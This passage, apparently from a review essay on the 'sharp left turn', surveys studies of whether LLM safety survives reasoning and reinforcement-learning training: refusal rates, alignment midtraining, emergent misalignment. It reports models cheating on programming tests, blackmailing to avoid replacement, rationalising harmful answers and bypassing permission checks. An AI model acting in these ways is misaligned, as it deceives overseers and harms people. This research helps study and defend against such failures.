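Repairing a model afterward can also take little training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) studied VibeThinker-3B, a small model with extensive reasoning training. It gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was built on. Further training on 30 prompts, half of them harmful, lowered the rate to 9.9%, and the model's score on 200 mathematics problems barely changed (93.0% to 92.5%). This was a single training run, and the same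 AI model supplied the rewards and graded the final test. Still, neither repair needed the qualitatively new alignment technique that the strong form of the sharp left turn would require.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used five sets of harmful or sensitive requests to compare six models trained this way, and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, with their starting models.

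| Test set | Requests | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I-BeaverTails | 1,000 | A broad range of harmful requests |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Hate speech |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | Threats to physical safety |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Harmful questions |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Polarizing topics such as immigration |

One automatic grader scored each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another labeled it harmful or not. The next table gives the average change from each starting model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

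| Later training | Change in harm score | Change in share of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | −3.2 points (−4.1 to −2.3) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | +24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) |

Cho and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning maintains safety. Their results differed only slightly between two training algorithms, between models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and between mathematics and code.

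The starting models differ in an important way that the averages don't show. Weighting the five test sets by size reproduces the average changes in harmful responses and shows where they come from. The last column shows accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful responses | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% | Not clearly reported |
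| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.1% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% | 10.0% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
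| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | 13.3% → 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | 13.3% → 53.3% |

All of the average improvement under reinforcement learning comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful responses to 60% of the requests and so had few refusals to lose. The other four models became slightly worse. The safest starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, worsened the most. Its harmful responses on I-BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But it worsened far less than the two models made from the same starting model by supervised fine-tuning.

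The reinforcement learning also improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct very little. Its gain on the AIME was only one more correct answer, if the test had the usual 30 problems. Before this training, it already scored 95.5% on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems that Cho and colleagues name as its training data. The two clear, large gains from reinforcement learning came in models without instruction tuning, the stage at which developers usually teach refusals. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning greatly increases the capabilities of a model with substantial safety training, which is the case that matters most for the sharp left turn.

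### The theorem

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect safety to survive. For any one prompt, a model can respond along many different lines. Call one of them r, its chance of success g(r), and its chance of being safe s(r). Training rewards success but charges a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible trained model then gives each line of response the probability

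new probability of r = old probability of r × w(r) / E[w], where w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

E[w] is the average of w under the starting model. Training thus makes successful lines more likely and leaves the proportions among equally successful lines unchanged. The theorem says that

|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

The covariance Cov(s, w) is positive if more successful lines of response tend to be safer and negative if they tend to be less safe. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change, however much the success rate rises.

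The theorem therefore allows a capability jump with no loss of safety, but only because it assumes that success and safety are unrelated. Soares and Yudkowsky would deny this for difficult tasks, where they expect restraints to hinder success. Suppose an AI agent completes a task in 1% of its attempts. It bypasses a permission check in 60% of the successful attempts and in 1% of the failed ones, so before training it respects the check 98.4% of the time. If training makes every attempt succeed, with the same mix of strategies as the earlier successes, the agent respects the check only 40% of the time. The early safety score was accurate, but it mostly reflected failed attempts. Measuring safety separately on the few successful attempts would give a better forecast.

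### What the worst case allows

For prompts where success and safety are related, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound, the square root of the χ² divergence between the trained and starting models. This divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed. Suppose training moves nearly all the probability onto responses that together had probability q before, and keeps their proportions. Each of those responses becomes 1/q times as likely, so the divergence is q × (1/q)² − 1, and the bound becomes

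|change in safety| ≤ √(1/q − 1)

Cho and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows directly from their result. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter limit. It shows that keeping only the responses that a safety filter accepts can change any score between 0 and 1 by at most 1 − q. The same calculation applies to keeping only the responses that succeed.

| Earlier probability of the responses that training favors (q) | Bound from Cho and colleagues | Limit from Lee and colleagues |
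|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 0.99 |

Safety is a probability, so it cannot change by more than 1. The bound from Cho and colleagues therefore rules out no change in safety once q is one half or less. Before the sudden gain that Sun and colleagues produced, under 1% of the model's programs passed every test. In such a case, a model could go from almost always safe to almost never safe even under the sharper limit.

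A more basic problem is that the proof finds the best set of responses to each prompt separately. A real model answers all prompts with the same parameters, so training it on arithmetic can change how it responds to a request for a weapon. The training prompts in these experiments were mathematics or programming problems, for which nearly every response is safe. The training objective does not include harmful requests, so the theorem does not determine how the trained model responds to them.

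Cho and colleagues suggest that success and safety become independent if the reward is zero outside the target task. This would hold if the training included harmful requests and gave every response to them a reward of zero, because the penalty would keep the model's responses to those requests unchanged. The claim does not follow for requests that never appear in training. The theorem does not explain how well their models kept refusing, which is an experimental finding about generalization between prompts.

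### Why reinforcement learning usually disturbs less

Research on forgetting offers a better explanation. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning often makes it imitate text it would rarely have written. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning matches supervised fine-tuning's performance on a new task while moving less far from the starting model. It measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Cho and colleagues also use in their training penalty. Measured only on the new task, the distance predicted how much models forgot of earlier tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning that distance accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

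*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a simplified model made of bell curves, however, supervised fine-tuning could cause less forgetting when the starting distribution had a single peak, while reinforcement learning caused less when there were several. The case with several peaks is probably closer to a language model with many separate skills.

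These results are about forgetting earlier tasks, not refusals, but they suggest weaker protection during a large capability gain. Lee and colleagues show that moving all the probability onto responses that had probability q requires a KL distance of at least ln(1/q). This minimum is about 0.7 when the model already succeeds half the time and 4.6, more than six times as large, when it succeeds 1% of the time. It depends on the size of the gain, not its speed. If forgetting continues to follow distance, learning a skill the model barely has should cause more forgetting than improving a familiar one.

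### Why the studies disagree

Studies that report a safety cost from reasoning training often compare models that differ in several ways at once, including the starting model. Yong and Bach list Nvidia's Nemotron as trained only by reinforcement learning, and it also became much less safe than the ordinary Qwen model they compared it with. But they note that its training began from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the safety loss could have happened at that earlier stage. They list another model, UniReason, only as reinforcement learning from Qwen3, which leaves open whether its starting point had any safety training.

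Safety also varies widely among reasoning models. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several on StrongReject. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of safe answers ranged from 14% for the smallest to 72% for the largest. A thinking version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters reached 95%. Yin and colleagues also found wide variation in a group that included both distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning.

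Who writes the training answers seems to matter as much as their subject. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-1.7B to be safer, using the same prompts for both. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 36% of StrongReject requests. After training on SafeChain, a dataset of safe answers from a larger model, the figure rose to 58%. When the model learned from its own answers, which it wrote after being told to refuse harmful requests, the figure fell to 10%. That instruction also changed the content of the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. It still shows that training on data chosen for safety can reduce refusals.

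The Olmo 3 checkpoints show the effect of the reward. Latif and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers on two tests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

| Olmo 3 version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after preference tuning and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
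| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after preference tuning and reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Base model plus reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 35.1% | 39.2% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly lowered the base model's score on one test and slightly raised it on the other, which fits the small changes Cho and colleagues found. Other rewards had much larger effects. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell to 10.3% after training on instruction following and rose to 55.7% after training on general tasks. The base model had little safety training to lose, so these results show how a reward changes willingness to answer rather than how well earlier safety training survives.

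In both the Instruct and Think versions, preference tuning raised the unsafe rate, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The Think version was less safe than the Instruct version at every stage, but its training data and objectives also differed, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap to reasoning alone.

Training can also reward safety directly. Peng and colleagues trained two distilled models on 3,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 harmful requests, and 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. They began some of the models' reasoning with a misleading passage, which the models had to recover from to earn a high reward. The models became safer and kept their mathematical ability.

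How the size of the capability gain affects safety is harder to assess. Of the two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, OpenThinker gained more on the AIME but gave harmful responses much less often than s1.1, so a larger gain does not always mean a larger loss of safety. But reinforcement learning from the same starting model produced hardly any gain, so comparing it with fine-tuning can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount learned. The experiment with 50 safety examples is more informative because it kept the gain in reasoning and removed nearly all of the safety loss.

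Differences in measurement add to the disagreement. Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and found that turning thinking on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. In a study that compares a thinking model with a non-thinking predecessor, this effect will be wrongly attributed to training.

Small changes may also be noise. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran the same test three times on the same saved models, using 50 harmful requests sampled four times each. Between the earlier and later checkpoints, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. Only the second result was statistically significant, and anyone who had done only that run would have reported a loss of safety.

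Most of these studies measure only how models answer harmful requests. *MortalMATH* (2026) instead gave models prompts in which a user describes an emergency while asking for help with math. Specialized reasoning models often carried on with the algebra, while more general models did so less often. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards causes this difference, but their evidence is only correlational because they did not control how the models were trained.

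### Losing alignment while capability recovers

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied what harmless training does to a behavior that earlier alignment training had installed. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to protect its own interests. One version had only supervised fine-tuning. The other first went through midtraining on synthetic documents. The researchers measured how often each model committed murder or exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system) in simulated scenarios. The original Qwen3-32B did so in roughly 40% to 46% of trials, and the version with only fine-tuning in about 10%.

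Alignment training had lowered accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from about 70% to 46% in the version with only fine-tuning. De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both versions on ordinary instructions with answers written by the original Qwen3-32B. The models' GPQA scores recovered, but their misbehavior increased. At its worst point, the version with only fine-tuning had lost 88% of the improvement in behavior, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

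The model was regaining an ability it had before alignment training, and its science and misbehavior scores were both moving back toward those of the original model. An experimenter looking at a graph could easily mistake this for a small sharp left turn, because both scores rise together during harmless training. The same mistake could happen with any model whose alignment training had temporarily lowered its capability. Testing the model before alignment training as well as after it would show whether the later gain was new.

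The order of training made a large difference. When the researchers mixed about 3,000 of the ordinary examples into the alignment data from the start, the model scored 69% on GPQA and misbehaved in only 4% of trials. In an earlier run, which added such examples after the alignment training, the model scored 71% but misbehaved in 41% of trials, about as often as the original model. The two runs did not share a checkpoint, so the exact difference is uncertain, but high capability and good behavior were clearly compatible. All the later training was supervised fine-tuning, and de la Fuente and Conmy leave open whether the good behavior would survive reinforcement learning aimed at new capabilities.

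## Whether values trained in before reinforcement learning survive it

In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, the model that went through midtraining before its alignment examples kept more of its good behavior than the model that skipped it. Other researchers have proposed this idea as a general method called alignment midtraining, or alignment pretraining when it starts earlier. Before a model learns to act as an assistant, developers train it on many documents about how a well-behaved AI acts and why. They hope the values in these documents will guide what the model learns in all later training, including reinforcement learning.

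### Why start so early

If the CoinRun agent had valued coins before reinforcement learning, it might have learned to seek them instead of running to the right. Early values might also guide a model in situations that later training leaves out, since developers can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation it will encounter.

A model that picks up a wrong goal early in its later training, and then realizes it is being trained, could pretend to be aligned to protect that goal. If it starts that training with roughly the right values, it may never pick up the wrong goal. Nobody has shown this, but it explains why the proposal matters for the sharp left turn. Developers would set the system's goal, Soares's free parameter, before the system learned most of its reasoning skill, though the goal might still change afterward.

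### Documents about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice. The AIs take the aligned option in one model's documents and the misaligned option in the other's. The documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI avoided the alternative.

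The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned option always offers something useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in about two-thirds of the questions, and the researchers kept the rest out of the documents.

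| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones and helped more than removing the discussion. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only near the end of training, so a developer could try this on an existing base model. The method lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

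The effect also lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs also chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

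These results come from small models, with one training run each, answering short multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so their result provides little evidence about whether the values would survive the stage of training that produces the largest gains in reasoning.

### The same documents, followed by reasoning training

OpenAI filled that gap using a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs (roughly 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The company left out safety training so that it would not hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents.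 The models had similar scores on difficult science questions and competitive programming, so capability can't explain differences in their alignment.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models finished in the expected order, with the one trained on text about aligned AIs first. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-back questions. During reinforcement learning, the score of the model trained on text about misaligned AIs rose and then fell, while the other two models' scores stayed level or slipped slightly.

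The order did not hold across seven chat tests, which covered behaviors including deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic and willingness to remove safety checks. The two midtrained models scored about the same on five of them. On a sixth, which measures concern for human well-being in hard cases, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs did better. The model trained on text about aligned AIs did better only on the seventh, a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it. Both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither kind of text, which suggests to OpenAI that training on text about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the text is aligned.

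Tests of the three models as agents showed no consistent pattern. The tests included chances to break rules secretly and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Averaged over all the tests, the models did not differ significantly.

Alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, even though the training rewarded correct answers and did not target safety. This is evidence against the broad claim that training for capability reduces alignment. On the realistic tests, more reinforcement learning made a larger difference than any of the text the models were trained on beforehand.

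The result is weaker evidence against a sharp left turn, because the models had no safety training and so had little established good behavior to lose. The rising scores show alignment being gained more than retained. Some of the rise may also reflect greater capability, since a model that reasons better can more easily work out which response a test favors. The exception, blackmail, is a reason for concern because it was the chat test in which the model's own replacement was at stake, and Soares and Yudkowsky expect dispositions of that kind to fail first. But one test that failed to improve is limited evidence, especially when scores on willingness to remove oversight did improve.

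The documents clearly changed the model's choices only on questions like those they contained, and some of that change remained after reasoning training. OpenAI cautions that it tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may be too few.

### A few contrary examples

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests how much opposition a planted motive can withstand. It uses an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow the Charter, a set of rules that shares work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions cost, or it can follow the Coin motive and choose the cheapest crew. No model had seen the Charter before, so earlier training could not have taught it the rules.

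The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice of crew. On test assignments where the motives lead to different choices, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As supporters of early training hope, it determined which motive the model followed after fine-tuning on examples that fit both.

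Then they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the planted motive. The Charter model then followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. So few examples could have this much effect because the other 98% fit both motives equally well. Nearly all the evidence about which motive to follow came from the 164, and it all pointed the same way.

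A developer who only talked to the Charter model would have missed the change. Its answers still showed knowledge of the rules, endorsed them and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as those of the version trained without contrary examples.

Reinforcement learning weakened the Charter motive even though no training example contradicted it. The researchers rewarded a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters on assignments where the Charter and profit motives agree. After supervised fine-tuning on such assignments, Charter documents had raised the rate of Charter choices by 34 percentage points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and the models tended to favour profit regardless of which documents they had read. When the model reasoned first, the documents moderately increased Charter choices, though this effect shrank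 slightly over 256 steps. The model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers can't yet tell whether it was ignoring some of the rules or failing to recall them.

Most of these conditions had a single training run, and the setting is simple. Baines and colleagues also copied published methods, and they expect that AI companies have better ones. Even so, a company's training data could easily contain one misleading example in fifty.

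A planted belief can fail to prevent misalignment even when it holds up under much harder questioning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) as a way to help developers find those flaws. The model defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. They hoped that, with this belief, it would learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks with faulty tests, it was more misaligned than a model that had not been given the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Giving the model a similar message in its instructions during training did prevent the wider misalignment.

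The same method worked when Jose and Stastny wrote other documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical opinions. Models that learned to hack then adopted those opinions. They conclude that documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one, such as the association between cheating and being a bad AI. The invented Charter was also new to its model, which may be why it worked so well until something contradicted it.

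O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to exploit this by inventing a word. In their documents, AIs may misbehave when this word appears in their instructions, but not otherwise. They then fine-tuned a model with 120 billion parameters on dangerous advice, with the word present, and tested it without the word. Misaligned behavior on tests unlike the advice fell from 41% to 17%. But the result did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and instructions that merely resembled the training ones brought back some of the misbehavior.

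### Rewards that oppose a trained character

The motives in these studies came mainly from documents. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave a model a more thorough character before opposing it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favor America. Training had three stages: documents about the rules, fine-tuning on answers that follow them, and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers complied. The cheese rule makes the effect of training easy to see because the original model had no such preference.

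In the first of two experiments, the researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests at the start and 82% after 60 steps. The models with a trained character reached 60% in the same time and had almost caught up after 120 steps. They reached only 65% when the researchers also kept rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts. The rule against harm contributed little to the delay, because a model whose constitution lacked that rule was slowed about as much.

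The character did change how the models explained themselves. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found, except that here training directly rewarded the violation. The models broke their rule even though they still remembered it.

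The second experiment rewarded the models in programming environments where they could cheat. They learned to cheat on similar tasks despite the rule against it, and mixing in training on the constitution made no difference. More of the character survived outside programming. On short writing tasks with an obvious way to cheat, these models cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. Rewarding harmful answers made the original model lie more on a test of honesty but hardly affected the models with a trained character.

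Before the opposing rewards, the models almost always followed both invented preferences, choosing the listed cheese and the American company. Afterwards the cheese preference had mostly survived, but the preference for America had often eroded. It eroded even when no reward opposed the constitution, and even when training still rewarded following it. How often a model shows a preference is therefore a poor guide to how long the preference will last.

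Khursheed and colleagues do not explain the difference, but better reasons for one preference do not account for it. They compared a constitution that gave no reasons, one that simply assigned the rules, and one that derived the other rules from loyalty to America, and none preserved its preferences consistently better than the others. They trained each character only once, in a single small model, so they could have missed small differences between constitutions.

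### Training a property to persist

The best evidence that developers can make alignment last comes from training for it during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic conversations that call for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was ordinary training tasks. The researchers trained a comparison model on ordinary tasks alone, using the same amount of computing power.

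The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 alignment and health tests that were not part of its training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. It also did at least as well on every capability test, and its score on a set of realistic software tasks rose from 23% to 31%. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, the alignment gains disappeared, so the improvement came from what the training rewarded.

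The gains also extended well beyond the subject of the training. In one version, the added conversations were only about health. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, that version scored 0.40 for not cheating, while the comparison model scored 0.14. This is some evidence against the view that capabilities generalize further than alignment, because an alignment property spread from medicine to code.

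Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the improvement in two ways. First they told each model to play a careless medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the other model's from 0.46 to 0.34. Both responded equally well to instructions to be a careful adviser, so the training had made the other model harder to steer toward harmful behavior without making it harder to steer in general.

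The second attempt comes closer to testing whether values trained in earlier survive. The researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far alignment scores fell.

| Test | Fall in a model with no reinforcement learning | Fall after reinforcement learning on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health conversations with professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
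| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The medical advice got worse in both models, as the fine-tuning intended, but much less of the damage spread in the second model. However, this test used a different comparison model, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. If it did, that would be good news for a different reason, because it would mean that extensive capability training makes existing behavior harder to dislodge, though it would presumably entrench bad behavior too.

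Part of the gain on the alignment tests came from the model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13% to 24% of responses on those tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to behave well in artificial tests.

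The study does not show that these traits would survive a later round of reinforcement learning that did not reward them. Training rewarded good behavior throughout, and the later attacks, which used instructions and fine-tuning on bad advice, did not give the model any new capability.

### What the lasting properties have in common

The studies differ most clearly in whether later rewards support, ignore or oppose the property. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable case in *Teaching Claude Why*. At the AI company Anthropic, they trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the constitution that the company writes for its Claude models. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. They then put several versions of a small model through reinforcement learning, and the benefit of the documents lasted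 while alignment continued to improve. But they had chosen training tasks that reward harmlessness, so the rewards supported what the documents taught. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it, and Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest they are right.

When later training is unrelated to the property, the outcome is harder to predict. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more considerate of animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model they had trained on questions and answers about animals. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, both scored about 52%. The second model had improved, but the first had also lost a third of its score, even though nothing in the tuning opposed what it had learned. In a separate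 experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of such documents, but reinforcement learning from an AI's feedback did not. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning usually moves a model less far from where it started.

Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of their documents survived supervised fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains this, since Tice and colleagues started from base models that had never had instruction tuning. Tice and colleagues' later training also included many safety examples, which may have helped preserve the model's behavior even though they dealt mostly with misuse, not with AIs seeking power.

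Practicing a value affects whether a model keeps it, as does reading about it. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that always followed the Charter but needed only five of its seven rules. Reading about the other two rules raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following them from 19% to 53%, but raised a smaller model's rate only from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting, the researchers taught models an invented programming language and then fine-tuned them on programs that used only half of its special rules, after which the models used the other half less often. A developer can't safely let a model practice declining a real chance to take power, so developers may have to rely on description to teach some of the most important values.

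A model can also keep following a value when it gives up little by doing so, but abandon it when it would give up more. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the Charter's choice of crew cost than the cheapest crew. A Charter model that had never seen a contrary example followed the Charter about equally often at every price difference. After training on the 2% of contrary examples, it followed the Charter much less often as the difference grew. A gain in capability could have a similar effect, because a model that finds better ways to break a rule gives up more reward by keeping it. None of these studies measured a value before and after such a gain in capability.

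## Whether misalignment appears suddenly or gradually during training

Most of the retention studies tested a model before and after some stretch of training, so they show how much of a value survived but not when the rest disappeared. Timing matters for reproducing a sharp left turn. If misalignment appears within a few training steps, researchers can check whether a new skill appeared in the same steps. If it builds up gradually from the start, its overlap with any particular capability gain is weaker evidence that the two are linked, though developers get more warning. The most closely studied case is emergent misalignment.

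### One bad lesson that spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes their experiment. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. It therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not only on learning to write insecure code.

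OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers an explanation in which fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already learned to represent in pretraining, without adding a new ability. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its first suggestion was to rob a bank. The model contained a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

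### A turn in the adapter

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues reported that the change is abrupt. They left the language model's own parameters alone and trained a tiny add-on called a rank-1 adapter, which changes the output of one part of the network as follows:

new output = old output + s × (a · x) × b

Here x is the activity entering that part of the network and s is a fixed scale. The vector a determines what the adapter responds to, and b is the direction in which it pushes the model. Everything the adapter learns is in a and b, so researchers can track how these vectors change during training. They draw arrows from a vector's position at one step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine similarity between the arrows is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed course. Turner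 and colleagues saw a sharp turn, which they linked to a transition from aligned to misaligned behavior.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *An Emergent Mirage*, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and also in the opposite order, testing it along the way with eight harmless questions. The model quickly became broadly misaligned. The turning measure also spiked at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but not at the same time as misaligned answers rose. The spike did not recur in the later phases, when the measure went up and down whether the model was getting better or worse.

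This is good evidence that the turn is not a dependable sign of misalignment. It is weaker evidence that the turn and misalignment were unrelated in the first phase, because the spike came from a run with the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores Rao and colleagues compare it with appear to come from a run with a much larger adapter.

Their most useful result concerns recovery. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of training on risky advice then had no effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. OpenAI had earlier brought a model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. That result may well hold, but fast recovery alone is not evidence of a sharp boundary between aligned and misaligned states,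 because a superficial difference between datasets can cause it.

### Measuring the drift directly

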